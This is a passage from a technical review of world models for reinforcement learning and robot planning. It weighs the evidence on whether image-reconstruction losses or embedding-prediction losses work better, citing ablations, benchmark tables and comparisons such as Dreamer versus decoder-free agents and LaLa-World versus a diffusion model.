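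Alonso, Jelley and colleagues argued in *Diffusion for World Modeling* (2024) that small visual details can matter a great deal. Their model, DIAMOND, uses diffusion to predict the next frame of an Atari game as an image. They compared it with IRIS, which predicts an autoencoder's discrete tokens. IRIS's predicted frames sometimes showed an enemy as a reward, or the reverse. The two may differ by only a few pixels, but an agent should avoid enemies and collect rewards. DIAMOND's frames had none of these errors, and agents trained with it generally scored higher on the games compared. DIAMOND also needed three network passes per frame, while IRIS needed 16.

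The comparison covered image diffusion and discrete reconstruction latents and included no JEPA. It suggests that a compressed latent can lose important details even when it is trained with an image loss. But the two models also differ in how they predict, so the errors could have come from IRIS's predictor instead of its autoencoder.

Karmann and colleagues' Pong game comes closest among the embedding experiments to testing the same concern, because the ball is small and the game depends on it. With tuned settings, LeWorldModel had a probe error for the ball of 0.16 when the encoder had seen the frame and 0.47 after five predicted steps. MotionJEPA, which was trained without an image loss, had errors of 0.005 and 0.12.

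## Experiments that switch image reconstruction on and off

To test whether an image loss helps an agent act better, researchers train the same agent with and without that loss and compare the scores. Probes can't show this because they only measure what a latent contains. Removing one part of a system to see what it contributes is called an ablation. Most of the ablations here use versions of Dreamer, whose decoder is easy to remove because the agent never needs it to choose an action.

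### How Dreamer learns behaviour without decoding

Dreamer trains its world model and its policy in alternation. For the world model, Hafner and colleagues draw 50 recorded sequences of 50 frames each. The encoder computes a latent $s_t$ for every frame from the image $x_t$, the previous latent and the previous action. The loss for one frame is

$$-\ln q(x_t \mid s_t) \;-\; \ln q(r_t \mid s_t) \;+\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(s_t \mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1},x_t)\,\big\|\,q(s_t \mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1})\big).$$

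The loss terms measure how well the model reconstructs the image, how well it predicts the reward $r_t$, and how far the forecast latents are from the encoded ones. The last term somewhat discourages encoding unpredictable detail, such as leaves and ripples, even when the latents are also trained to reconstruct images.

To train the policy, Dreamer starts from each of the 2,500 latents and rolls the predictor forward for 15 steps, with the policy choosing the actions. One network estimates the reward at each of the 37,500 predicted latents, and another estimates the rewards beyond the last step. Training then adjusts the policy to raise these estimates.

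The decoder reconstructs only the 2,500 recorded frames, not the 37,500 predicted ones, so the image loss can affect behaviour only by shaping the latents.

### Early results favoured images

Hafner and colleagues compared three versions of Dreamer on 20 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, in which simulated bodies have to walk, balance or reach for things. They trained each version five times. One version kept the image loss. Another replaced it with a contrastive loss in which all the images in the batch were candidates for each latent. The third learned only from rewards.

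The image loss gave the best results on most tasks. The contrastive version solved about half of them, and rewards alone weren't enough.

The contrastive loss may have been too easy to minimize. Picking one image out of 2,500 takes only about 11 bits of information. Once a latent contains enough to tell the images in a batch apart, adding more detail barely lowers the loss, whereas an image loss keeps falling as the latent captures more of the picture.

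Dreamer with its image loss also needed far less data than agents without a world model. It averaged 823 points out of 1,000 after five million environment steps, while D4PG, one of the best of those agents, averaged 786 after 100 million. These scores are now dated, but they show that an agent can predict images in training and still be highly sample-efficient.

*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) describes a test of DreamerV2, the second version of Dreamer, in which reward errors could not change the latents, so mainly the images shaped them. Across 55 Atari games, scores rose in 15, fell in 22 and stayed level in 18. The paper suggests that latents less closely tied to past rewards may work better in unfamiliar situations.

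In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) trained DreamerV3 on 14 varied tasks, stopping either the image reconstruction errors or the reward and value errors from shaping the latents. Performance depended mostly on the image errors.

When the DreamerV3 test blocked the image errors, however, no embedding loss replaced them. The latents then learned only from rewards, values and the gap between forecast and encoded latents, which can be small even when the latents contain almost no information. The test therefore compares learning from images with learning from rewards, rather than with learning from embeddings.

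### Predicting images or only rewards

Babaeizadeh, Saffar and colleagues (2020), in *Models, Pixels, and Rewards*, made a similar comparison for agents that search for actions with CEM and have no policy. Their simplest model predicts only the rewards of an action sequence. The other four also learn to predict images, but differ in whether they roll out predicted images or latents, and in whether they estimate reward from the image or the latent.

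The agents first collected their own data on seven Control Suite tasks, taking a million environment steps on each. The researchers averaged results over three runs. The reward-only model consistently did worst.

But an agent with a poor model also collects poor data, so a low score could have either cause. Babaeizadeh and colleagues therefore pooled the recordings from all the agents, 1.25 million training samples per task, and trained every model again on the same pool. The maximum score is 1,000:

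| Task | Reward only | Rollout in images, reward from image | Rollout in images, reward from latent | Rollout in latents, reward from latent | Rollout in latents, reward from image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah run | 217 | 503 | 490 | 502 | 282 |
| Reacher easy | 996 | 981 | 999 | 994 | 993 |
| Cartpole swing-up | 258 | 685 | 406 | 413 | 281 |
| Cartpole balance | 415 | 979 | 924 | 544 | 411 |
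| Finger spin | 171 | 148 | 244 | 373 | 259 |
| Ball in cup | 985 | 910 | 949 | 996 | 932 |
| Walker walk | 300 | 568 | 731 | 552 | 383 |
| Average | 477 | 682 | 677 | 625 | 506 |

Three of the four image-predicting models do much better on average than the reward-only model. The fourth, which rolls out latents and then decodes them to estimate rewards, barely beats it, so an image loss doesn't guarantee a good planner. The model that both rolls out and estimates rewards in latent space is the closest to Dreamer, and it gets most of the benefit of predicting images without decoding any during planning.

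Babaeizadeh and colleagues also varied how much of the image this latent model had to predict. Its input was always the whole frame, but its loss covered only a central part. Scores rose and training became more stable as that part grew. Cropping can remove something important from the target, such as a cart near the edge, but the same trend appeared when they kept the whole scene and lowered its resolution instead.

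None of the five models predicts embeddings without an image loss. The study gives good reason to predict more than rewards, but the extra target doesn't have to be an image.

### Moving backgrounds

Image losses are well suited to the Control Suite because the camera shows a simple body in front of a plain background, and almost everything that moves matters to the task.

In *Temporal Predictive Coding For Model-Based Planning In Latent Space*, Nguyen, Shu and colleagues (2021) replaced the backgrounds with natural videos. Their agent uses a contrastive loss to encode whatever helps predict the next latent. It outperformed existing methods with the video backgrounds and was competitive with the best of them on the ordinary scenes.

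*Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control* (2021) helps clarify what goes wrong by testing agents on images with distractors. Dreamer, which reconstructs the full image, had the lowest scores. TIA, which tries to separate the relevant parts of the image from the rest, did moderately better. The researchers then added an image loss to their own agent, but told it which parts of the image were relevant and had it reconstruct only those. This worked much better than Dreamer or TIA and was the best result one could expect from any reconstruction loss.

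The harm therefore comes from reconstructing irrelevant pixels, not from having a decoder. Reconstructing only the relevant pixels is hard outside a simulator, though, because nobody supplies a mask of them.

At first, decoder-free agents struggled even on clean scenes. *MuDreamer* (2024) recounts how several groups improved on Dreamer's original contrastive loss until they could compete with reconstruction on some Control Suite tasks. Small design choices mattered a lot. *Dreaming* (2020), for example, trains its latents to predict several steps ahead with a separate linear predictor. Replacing that with the agent's ordinary predictor lowered the score from 868 to 232 on a reaching task and from 752 to 263 on a finger-turning task. Scores varied widely between runs, but a result for one embedding loss is clearly weak evidence about another.

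### Dreamer without a decoder

By 2026 several decoder-free versions could match DreamerV3. Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, kept DreamerV3's predictor, reward loss and policy training and replaced only the image loss. Their encoder turns each frame into an embedding $e_t$, and the agent combines this with its memory to form the latent. A single linear layer then maps the latent to a vector $k_t$, which has to match $e_t$. The loss comes from Barlow Twins, an earlier method for learning from images:

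$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \alpha \sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}^2.$$

Here $C_{ij}$ is the correlation between entry $i$ of $k_t$ and entry $j$ of $e_t$ over a batch of frames. If the latent contained no information about the image, every correlation would be near zero and each entry would add 1 to the loss. The second sum discourages duplicate entries, as VICReg's covariance term does.

Both vectors describe the same frame, so this loss doesn't involve predicting the future. R2-Dreamer learns to do that from another loss term, also used in Dreamer, that compares predicted latents with encoded ones.

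R2-Dreamer's average scores were close to DreamerV3's on 20 Control Suite tasks and 50 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. It did much better than DreamerV3 on DMC-Subtle, five Control Suite tasks in which Morihira and colleagues shrank the important objects. The target in the reaching task is a third of its usual size, and the ball in the ball-and-cup task is a twelfth of its usual size.

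For these scores, Morihira and colleagues ran the official DreamerV3 code, but they built R2-Dreamer on their own reimplementation, so the loss is not quite the only difference between the two agents. They did compare training times within their own code, where a million steps of a walking task took 4.4 hours with R2-Dreamer and 7.0 hours with Dreamer. The official version took 6.6 hours.

DreamerPro, an older decoder-free agent that Morihira and colleagues also reimplemented, took 10.4 hours because it has to process altered copies of each image, so removing a decoder doesn't always save computation. Without these alterations, which are small random shifts, DreamerPro performed almost as badly as a Dreamer with no decoder and nothing in its place. Adding the same shifts to R2-Dreamer helped slightly on the ordinary tasks but hurt performance considerably on DMC-Subtle, where the shifts may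 distort the few pixels that matter.

*Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) presents NE-Dreamer, an agent with a small transformer that reads the latents and actions so far and predicts the embedding of the next frame. The loss is again Barlow Twins, but it now compares the predicted embedding with the next frame's actual embedding, as a JEPA does.

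NE-Dreamer scored far above DreamerV3, R2-Dreamer and DreamerPro on four "Rooms" tasks from DeepMind Lab. The tasks are first-person 3D mazes in which the agent has to remember where things are and rewards are rare. Each agent had 12 million parameters and 50 million environment steps.

*Dreamer-CDP* (2026) tested decoder-free agents in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game. Its version of Dreamer, which predicts a continuous embedding of each frame, scored 16.2%, compared with 14.5% for DreamerV3, a difference that could be due to chance ($p = 0.10$). With neither the embedding loss nor the image loss, the score was 3.2%. MuDreamer, which learns its latents from quantities linked to control, such as the agent's actions, scored 7.3%. *Dreamer-CDP* attributes this low score to the weak signal that actions provide in Crafter.

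| Decoder-free agent | Environment | Runs | Compared with DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2-Dreamer | 20 Control Suite tasks | 5 | About equal |
| R2-Dreamer | 50 Meta-World tasks | 5 | About equal |
| R2-Dreamer | 5 DMC-Subtle tasks | 5 | Much higher |
| NE-Dreamer | 20 Control Suite tasks, 1 million steps | 5 | About equal |
| NE-Dreamer | 4 DeepMind Lab Rooms tasks, 50 million steps | 5 | Much higher |
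| Dreamer-CDP | Crafter | 7 | 16.2% against 14.5% |
| MuDreamer | Crafter | 7 | 7.3% against 14.5% |

The ties on the Control Suite are weaker evidence than they look. Bredis and colleagues describe the benchmark as nearly saturated, meaning good agents already score close to the maximum, so two losses of quite different quality could tie there.

The Rooms result also needs careful interpretation, because NE-Dreamer differs from DreamerV3 in more than its loss. When Bredis and colleagues removed the transformer, performance collapsed. When they kept the transformer but had it match the current frame's embedding instead of the next one's, nearly all of the advantage disappeared. R2-Dreamer, which has no decoder either, was also far behind. The gain thus seems to come from using a memory of the past to predict ahead, since removing image reconstruction wasn't enough to produce it. The comparison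 didn't include an agent that used the same transformer to predict the next image, which would show whether predicting embeddings adds anything.

Model size may also affect the result. Hafner and colleagues tested a 200-million-parameter DreamerV3 on DeepMind Lab, with over 16 times as many parameters as in this comparison, and they found that larger versions scored higher and needed fewer steps. A small model has less capacity to represent both the maze and its wallpaper, so the image loss might do less harm at full size.

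Bredis and colleagues also trained decoders on the frozen latents of three agents. In the images decoded from Dreamer and R2-Dreamer, an important object sometimes appeared in one frame and faded in the next, although nothing in the room had changed. The object stayed visible in the images decoded from NE-Dreamer. Dreamer may have failed to retain the object because an image loss gives small objects little weight.

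### Adding a decoder to LeWorldModel

Maes and colleagues ran the reverse experiment by adding an image reconstruction loss to LeWorldModel, which normally learns without a decoder. The success rate on Push-T fell from 96.0% to 86.0%. Both versions plan by comparing embeddings, so the decoder could affect the result only through training.

They suggest that the image loss makes the encoder keep visual details that don't help with control. Such details could do more harm in LeWorldModel than in Dreamer, because every detail in the embedding adds to the distance that LeWorldModel's planner minimizes, whereas Dreamer's policy is a trained network that can learn to ignore irrelevant details.

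The size of the effect is uncertain. The spread between training runs was 2.8 percentage points without the decoder and 7.5 with it. If each figure is the standard deviation of three runs, as in the paper's main test of training variance, the ten-point gap is only about twice its standard error.

Other changes to the training setup lowered success about as much. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units during training, and LeWorldModel's default is 10%. Raising the share to 20% lowered success to 85.3%, and removing dropout lowered it to 78%. A larger predictor reached 86.7% and a smaller one 80.7%. The defaults are the best of these settings for a model without a decoder, but a model with one might do better with others. The experiment shows that LeWorldModel doesn't need an image loss on Push-T, but it is weaker evidence that an image loss is harmful.

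All versions learned from the same 20,000 expert recordings, about 3.9 million time steps in total. With that much data on one simple scene, the embedding loss may already capture everything the planner needs. Maes and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison with fewer recordings, so their results don't show which loss needs less data.

### Learning Atari from two hours of play

Atari 100k tests data efficiency by limiting an agent to 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. Each action lasts four frames, so the agent gets 400,000 frames per game, or about two hours of play.

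EfficientZero, which Weirui Ye and colleagues published in 2021, has no decoder. It extends MuZero, which learns from rewards and values, with a loss that matches each predicted latent to the encoder's latent for the next frame. When Ye and colleagues removed their additions to MuZero one at a time, removing this loss hurt performance the most. Rewards and values can train good latents if an agent plays long enough, but with only two hours of play it needs a training target that provides more information per frame.

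In a 2024 revision of the DreamerV3 paper, Hafner and colleagues still listed EfficientZero as the best agent on the benchmark. DreamerV3, which uses an image loss, beat the other methods they compared, including IRIS. They caution that EfficientZero also searches through possible moves before acting, replays its most useful experiences more often and restarts levels early to see more varied situations. Its lead therefore can't be attributed to embeddings alone.

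Newer comparisons of the losses mostly use other benchmarks. R2-Dreamer and NE-Dreamer were built for tests on control tasks and mazes, and Dreamer variants are now also compared on Crafter. On Crafter, how an agent reuses its data can matter more than whether it predicts pixels. Replacing DreamerV3's image loss with an embedding loss changed the score by 1.7 percentage points, whereas a version that replays some experiences more often than others gained 4.9 points, reaching 19.4%.

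### When an image loss helps

A common explanation for these results is that predicting images gives the encoder plenty to learn from when rewards are rare, but wastes its capacity when much of the image is irrelevant. Rewards are rare in Minecraft, where DreamerV3 was the first agent to collect diamonds without human data or a hand-made curriculum. An episode lasts up to 36,000 steps and offers rewards for 12 milestones, apart from tiny ones for health. The images from one full episode contain about 440 million numbers to predict. Without image prediction, the encoder would have almost nothing to learn from until the agent happened to reach a milestone.

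This explains why images beat rewards, but an embedding also provides a target at every step. In Crafter, either an image loss or a good embedding loss reverses most of the drop to 3.2%. Dreamer-CDP scored 12.7% even when rewards didn't shape its latents. The early contrastive losses probably did worse than image reconstruction because they were poor embedding losses, not because pixels contain something that an embedding can't.

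Predicting images isn't always an advantage when rewards are rare, either. In Babaeizadeh and colleagues' pooled data, the reward-only model scored 996 and 985 on Reacher and Ball in cup, the two tasks with sparse rewards. The pool included recordings from agents that had found the rewards. Sparse rewards seem to be a problem mainly while an agent is still searching for them, so a team with good recordings may avoid the problem. The reward-only model did much worse on Cheetah run, where rewards are frequent, so it must have lacked something other than reward examples.

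The second half of the explanation also needs a change, because DreamerV3 falls well behind on DMC-Subtle, where the backgrounds are as plain as in the ordinary tasks. The important factor is how much of the image error comes from things the agent needs. A distracting video lowers that share by adding error elsewhere. Shrinking a target also lowers it, since a target reduced to a third of its width has a ninth of its original area and so about a ninth of its original share of the image error.

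The image loss didn't help LeWorldModel on Push-T, although by the same reasoning it should do well when the important objects are large and the rest of the scene is simple, as they are there. This is probably because the embedding loss had already captured the positions of the agent and the block, as the probes showed, so the decoder had little to add except irrelevant detail.

Moving backgrounds are the least settled case for the newest agents. Morihira and colleagues expect R2-Dreamer to cope with them but leave the test to future work. The result could depend on how the background moves. In Misra and colleagues' experiments, drifting diamonds hurt contrastive encoders more than encoders trained to predict images, and a loss like NE-Dreamer's might have the same weakness when the background is steadily passing traffic.

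## Planning comparisons on the same data

Many of the agents in those ablations act through a learned policy. Other systems plan by searching for actions that lead to the scene in a goal photograph, and their published results are hard to compare. *LaLa-World* (Song, Gu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the reported speed advantages of embedding models over video generators were measured on systems that differ in encoder, predictor size, training data and how actions are specified. Several studies train the competing models on the same recordings, and some also keep many other factors the same.

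### DINO-WM and its baselines

Zhou and colleagues designed DINO-WM, a world model, to learn from existing recordings, choose its actions by search at test time and work for any task in its environment. Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025) used it as the starting point for a study of design choices, *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?* In their description, DINO-WM has a small DINOv2 encoder and a six-layer transformer as the predictor. A linear layer turns the action into a short vector, which the model attaches to every feature vector in the encoder's grid. Each prediction skips ahead five time steps, so the predictor receives five actions at once. It trains on one, two and three frames of context simultaneously.

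Zhou and colleagues compared DINO-WM with other world models trained on the same recordings without rewards. In their supplement, they list DreamerV3 and DINO CLS as the strongest alternatives. DINO CLS uses the same frozen encoder as DINO-WM but keeps only one vector that summarizes the whole image. AVDC, the adapted video generator that must produce an image for every predicted step, was not among the strongest.

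An image loss doesn't separate the strong models from the weak ones here, since DreamerV3 learns with one and DINO CLS learns without one. DINO-WM's lead over DINO CLS probably comes from the spatial detail in the grid. It can't come from pretraining, because the two share an encoder. The comparison with DreamerV3 is less even, because DreamerV3 had to learn its visual features from the recordings alone and trained without the rewards it normally uses.

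### Pretrained features matter more than dropping the decoder

Song and colleagues retrained several of these models on five simulated tasks, again without rewards, and gave none of them the robot's joint readings. All the models used the same search settings. In Wall, a dot has to pass through an opening to reach its goal. In PointMaze, forces push a ball through a maze. The two MetaWorld tasks require a robot arm to reach a target, in one case around a wall. JEPA-WM is the improved version of DINO-WM that came out of Terver and colleagues' study. The table gives success rates:

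| Model | Wall | PointMaze | Push-T | MetaWorld reach | Reach around wall | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 28.1% | 8.3% | 16.7% | 12.5% | 22.9% | 17.7% |
| IRIS | 30.2% | 41.7% | 31.2% | 20.8% | 6.2% | 26.0% |
| LeWorldModel | 24.0% | 24.0% | 59.4% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 28.1% |
| DreamerV3 | 39.6% | 43.8% | 32.3% | 25.0% | 10.4% | 30.2% |
| DINO-WM | 90.6% | 59.4% | 65.6% | 52.1% | 43.8% | 62.3% |
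| JEPA-WM | 79.2% | 60.4% | 68.8% | 66.7% | 47.9% | 64.6% |
| LaLa-World | 95.8% | 56.2% | 81.2% | 75.0% | 52.1% | 72.1% |

DreamerV3 learns its latents with an image reconstruction loss and LeWorldModel learns them without one, but their average scores differ by less than a standard error. DINO-WM also has no reconstruction loss, but it uses pretrained features and scores more than twice as high as LeWorldModel. This suggests that good pretrained features help a planner much more than leaving out reconstruction does.

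DreamerV3 and LeWorldModel nearly tied overall but differed greatly on individual tasks. LeWorldModel did almost twice as well on Push-T, while DreamerV3 was clearly better at the two navigation tasks. LeWorldModel's penalty against collapse may work poorly in very simple scenes, as Maes and colleagues suspected after their own navigation test.

The comparison somewhat favors the models with pretrained encoders, because for DINO-WM, JEPA-WM and LaLa-World, Song and colleagues report whichever of two encoders, a small DINOv2 or a large DINOv3, did better on each task. With one encoder throughout, JEPA-WM would average 46.7% with DINOv2 or 58.9% with DINOv3. Both are well above 30%, but pretraining doesn't help on every task. On the MetaWorld tasks, JEPA-WM with DINOv2 succeeded in 20.8% and 4.2% of trials, no better than DreamerV3.

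The type of pretraining also matters. LaLa-World averaged 53.7 over a wider set of ten benchmarks with DINOv3 but 37.3 with SigLIP 2, an encoder trained to match images with text.

Song and colleagues matched the recordings and the search, but not the encoder size, latent size or pretraining images. DINOv3 is far larger than LeWorldModel's encoder and produces a grid of features instead of one vector. The table also lacks a model built on a large pretrained autoencoder, which would show whether pretraining with reconstruction helps as much.

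The success rates in this table should be compared only with each other. Maes and colleagues reported Push-T success rates of 96% for LeWorldModel and 92% for DINO-WM, far above the 59.4% and 65.6% in this table, even though Maes also worked on *LaLa-World*.

### How much the details of an embedding model matter

Terver and colleagues varied one part of DINO-WM at a time. They used simulated tasks and DROID, a large collection of recordings from real robot arms. Their best settings were quite different for the two kinds of data:

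| Choice | Simulated navigation | Real-robot recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | DINOv2, small | DINOv3, large |
| Predictor depth | 6 layers | 12 layers |
| Longest rollout in the training loss | 2 steps | 6 steps |
| Frames of context in training | 3 | 5 |

Larger encoders and deeper predictors helped consistently on DROID but brought no improvement in simulation. A team that tests only on simple simulated scenes could therefore conclude that small models are enough.

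Context length had one of the clearest effects. Models trained on two frames did much better than models trained on one, which can't infer velocity from a single frame. Very long contexts hurt performance, partly because fewer recordings are long enough to supply them.

Joint readings helped consistently. Without them, the arm in MetaWorld got close to its goal and then oscillated around it. A small movement near the goal hardly changes the embedding, so the planner can't determine which way to move from the embedding distance alone.

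CEM with squared distance worked best overall for the search. Following the gradient worked better on MetaWorld, where the cost falls smoothly towards the goal, but it got stuck on navigation tasks that require a detour.

DINO encoders also beat V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2, which learned from video by predicting embeddings. Terver and colleagues attribute this to how sharply DINO features separate objects. If a moving block changes only a few feature vectors, the change is easier to predict than if information about the block is spread across many vectors.

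With the best settings combined, success rose from DINO-WM's 64.1% to 78.8% on Wall, from 44.8% to 58.2% on MetaWorld reach, and only from 66.0% to 70.2% on Push-T. The researchers trained each final model three times. V-JEPA 2-AC still had a higher success rate on one simulated kitchen task, placing an object, at 33.1% against 30.7%.

All three of these models predict embeddings, so differences of around 14 points can arise without any change in the kind of target. A gap of similar size between two kinds of world model may therefore have a cause other than the target.

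### LaLa-World against a diffusion model

LaLa-World predicts the features of a frozen encoder, as DINO-WM does, but its predictor is a language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. Templates turn each action into a sentence such as "move 2 left and 4 up". The language model takes as input the features of recent frames, the action sentence, and one placeholder for each feature vector of the next frame. It fills in all the placeholders in a single pass. The loss is the squared distance between the predicted and actual features.

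Describing actions in sentences lets one predictor learn both from robots whose actions have different numbers of dimensions and from ordinary video, where a caption describes what changed between two frames. The training set contains about 5.2 million transitions from simulators and robots and 1.4 million from videos and edited images.

For their main comparison, Song and colleagues trained LaLa-World and a diffusion model on this mixture. The diffusion model is adapted from RAEv2, an image generator that runs diffusion on DINOv3 features instead of reconstruction latents. Both models used the same DINOv3 encoder and sentences, and both predictors have about 0.8 billion parameters. Each model trained for 12 hours on eight H100 GPUs.

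| Model | Average planning score | Planning time relative to LaLa-World |
|---|---|---|
| LaLa-World | 59.4% | 1 |
| RAEv2, five denoising steps | 48.0% | 13.9 |
| RAEv2, one denoising step | 40.4% | 2.9 |

LaLa-World was ahead on six of seven benchmarks and tied with five-step RAEv2 on the seventh, MetaWorld reach. It passed 48.0% after two hours of training, which is why Song and colleagues put its training cost at a sixth of RAEv2's. (The averages mix success rates with a score for DROID, where no robot moves and the planner's actions are compared with the recorded ones. On that scale, an error of five centimetres in the final position gives 40 points.)

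This experiment compares two ways of predicting an embedding, direct regression and diffusion. Both predictors output DINOv3 features, both planners score a plan by its squared distance from the goal's features, and neither decodes an image to plan. The experiment can't show whether predicting embeddings is better than predicting pixels or reconstruction latents, although Song and colleagues call it a comparison between latent and generative world models.

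The two methods are closer than they may seem. RAEv2's training mixes the next frame's features $e$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$e^{(\tau)} = (1-\tau)\,e + \tau\,\epsilon.$$

The network learns to predict $\epsilon - e$ from this mixture, the current frame and the sentence. Planning starts from pure noise, at $\tau = 1$, and moves towards $\tau = 0$. At the start, the mixture contains no information about $e$, so under squared error the best possible prediction is $\epsilon$ minus the average of $e$ for that frame and action. If the planner takes only one step, the result is

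$$\epsilon - \big(\epsilon - \mathbb{E}[e \mid \text{frame, action}]\big) = \mathbb{E}[e \mid \text{frame, action}].$$

LaLa-World's loss trains it to output the same thing. With the same inputs and perfect training, one-step RAEv2 and LaLa-World would make the same predictions, so the 19-point gap between them mostly reflects how well each network learned in the time available. RAEv2 has to learn to remove noise at every level, and only part of that training improves its first step.

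With more steps, a diffusion model can produce one of several possible futures instead of their average. It has little chance to benefit from this on these benchmarks because, as Terver and colleagues point out, the dynamics in such tasks are deterministic, so there is usually only one future to predict. Five steps still raised RAEv2's score by 7.6 points, and more might raise it further, but Song and colleagues estimate that an evaluation with 50 steps would take 25 days on eight H100s.

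Most of the difference in planning time comes from the number of steps. Going from one step to five multiplied RAEv2's planning time by 4.8, which leaves a factor of 2.9. Part of this may be due to RAEv2's separate text encoder, a frozen language model with 0.6 billion parameters. LaLa-World needs no separate text encoder because its predictor also processes the sentence.

Several other things were not matched:

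- LaLa-World's predictor started from a language model, and RAEv2's from a network trained to generate ImageNet photographs.
- RAEv2's targets combine features from seven layers of DINOv3, so a shared encoder doesn't guarantee identical targets.
- RAEv2 receives only the current frame, while LaLa-World trains on one to three. Terver and colleagues' results suggest that this alone could matter.
- Song and colleagues tried several designs for LaLa-World's predictor, whereas RAEv2 kept a training recipe meant for generating images.

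In one ablation, LaLa-World's average over six benchmarks fell from 60.2 to 55.6 when its predictor started from random weights, which gives some idea of how much the starting weights matter. A drop of that size would still leave LaLa-World ahead of RAEv2, but nobody has tested how RAEv2 would do with better starting weights.

How much planning speed matters also depends on the search method. With LaLa-World, CEM evaluates 9,000 action sequences for a typical plan, about as many as in the LeWorldModel calculation. Because LaLa-World takes sentences, Song and colleagues could replace CEM with a general-purpose language model that proposes actions, receives their scores and revises its proposals. With Claude Opus 5 proposing actions, the planner succeeded in every Wall trial using 90 sequences, while CEM succeeded in 95.8% of trials. Compared with CEM, Opus 5 raised success on a kitchen reaching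 task from 40.6% to 53.1% but lowered it in PointMaze from 56.2% to 31.2%. GPT-6 Astra, using 8 to 96 sequences, did worse than CEM on all three tasks.

If a planner needs only 90 sequences, even a world model that takes 14 times as long per prediction would use less computation than LaLa-World does with CEM. The language model's computation would then be a significant part of the total.

### Six encoders under one diffusion model

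Nilaksh, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction or Semantics?*, ran the complementary experiment, keeping the diffusion model fixed and changing the latents it predicts. Three of their encoders come from autoencoders: the one in Stable Diffusion 3 (labelled VAE in the table below), VA-VAE and NVIDIA's Cosmos. The other three produce embeddings: V-JEPA 2.1, Web-DINO and SigLIP 2. They trained every model on BridgeV2, about 60,000 recordings of a real robot arm, with the same optimizer and schedule. Each model receives two past frames and the robot's actions, and generates one frame at a time in ten denoising steps.

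Predicting embeddings saved no computation in this setup. Every encoder gives the diffusion network 256 tokens per frame, and the length of each token affects only the first and last layers. With the large network, one pass takes 316.5 billion operations for Cosmos, which uses 16 numbers per token, and 318.7 billion for V-JEPA 2.1, which uses 1,024. The embedding models also need a decoder to turn their predictions into viewable images. Training the decoder and a small network that compresses the embeddings took 55 hours on four H100s, compared with six or seven hours for the small diffusion network.

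Nilaksh and colleagues mainly measured task success, action error and image quality. Task success is how often OpenVLA, an existing robot policy, completes a task when it acts inside the world model's generated video. A trial counts as a success only if two vision-language models both judge from the video that it succeeded. For action error, CEM is given a real starting point and searches for the action whose predicted latent best matches a real later frame. The error is the distance between that action and the one the robot took. The table reports image quality as FID, which measures how far generated frames differ statistically from real ones. Lower values are better for action error and FID.

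| Encoder | Success, small model | Success, large model | Action error, small | Action error, large | FID, small | FID, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 16.9% | 35.0% | 0.111 | 0.120 | 17.4 | 5.4 |
| VA-VAE | 17.5% | not tested | 0.097 | not tested | 15.5 | not tested |
| Cosmos | 24.4% | 40.6% | 0.112 | 0.132 | 16.9 | 9.2 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 34.4% | 35.0% | 0.084 | 0.093 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Web-DINO | 21.2% | 32.5% | 0.090 | 0.087 | 7.6 | 6.9 |
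| SigLIP 2 | 32.5% | 35.6% | 0.082 | 0.088 | 7.9 | 7.6 |

With the small diffusion network, the embedding models succeeded 9.8 percentage points more often on average (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 17.7). They also had lower action errors and, more surprisingly, better FID scores.

With the large network, embeddings no longer had an advantage in success rate. Cosmos had the highest rate, although most of the differences were within the margin of error, and VAE had the best FID. Nilaksh and colleagues think the larger network gives the policy clearer images. A small network may not have the capacity to model reconstruction latents well, so embeddings help most when computation is limited.

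The gap in action error grew from about 20% in favour of embeddings with the small network to almost 30% with the large one. This may be because the robot's movement, though present in both kinds of latents, is much easier to extract from V-JEPA 2.1's embeddings. When Nilaksh and colleagues trained a network to infer the robot's action from the latents of consecutive real frames, its predictions had a correlation of 0.83 with the true actions for V-JEPA 2.1 but only 0.51 for VAE.

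This advantage seems to depend on the camera setup. The researchers trained some of the small models further on recordings from three cameras. VAE's action error then fell to 0.047 and Cosmos's to 0.050, slightly below Web-DINO's 0.052 and V-JEPA 2.1's 0.056. Perhaps the extra views supply information about depth and position that is hard to extract from reconstruction latents of a single view. The images got worse for all four models, and much more so for the two autoencoders.

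When the extra network cut V-JEPA 2.1's tokens from 1,024 numbers to 96, the small model's success rate stayed about the same, at 36.2%, but the action error over four steps rose from 0.424 to 0.548, close to VA-VAE's 0.543. A compact embedding can therefore lose some of the detail that made the original useful for planning.

The models also made different kinds of mistakes. Those with autoencoder latents tended to get objects wrong, for instance distorting a basket or a towel while the video still looked coherent. Those with embeddings usually predicted the course of the task correctly but were less precise about geometry and contact. In one case, the model with V-JEPA 2.1 embeddings showed a drawer opening less far than it should have.

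There are no real-robot results to check the success rate against, so a world model that wrongly shows a failed grasp succeeding would score higher. The action search is easier than real planning because CEM starts from the true action. A low error shows that the search stayed near that action, but CEM might not have found it from scratch.

The study matched the data, the diffusion network and the number of tokens, but the encoders differ in more than their training loss. The embedding encoders have 300 to 430 million parameters, while the autoencoders' encoders have about 30 million. The embedding models' decoder also trained on BridgeV2, whereas the autoencoders kept their original decoders. Both differences probably favour embeddings.

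V-JEPA 2.1 did well here, while earlier V-JEPA models did worse than DINO in Terver and colleagues' tests. Terver and colleagues thought the earlier models lacked good features for individual image regions, which version 2.1 was designed to improve.

### LaLa-Policy and Cosmos Policy

Song and colleagues also turned LaLa-World into a policy, LaLa-Policy, and compared it with Cosmos Policy. Both learn from demonstrations to output a series of actions and a prediction of the future. Cosmos Policy predicts the reconstruction latents of future video frames, while LaLa-Policy predicts SigLIP 2 features. Neither policy uses its prediction to choose between actions, so the comparison tests what the two kinds of target contribute to training.

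| Policy and starting weights | LIBERO | RoboCasa, 50 demonstrations per task |
|---|---|---|
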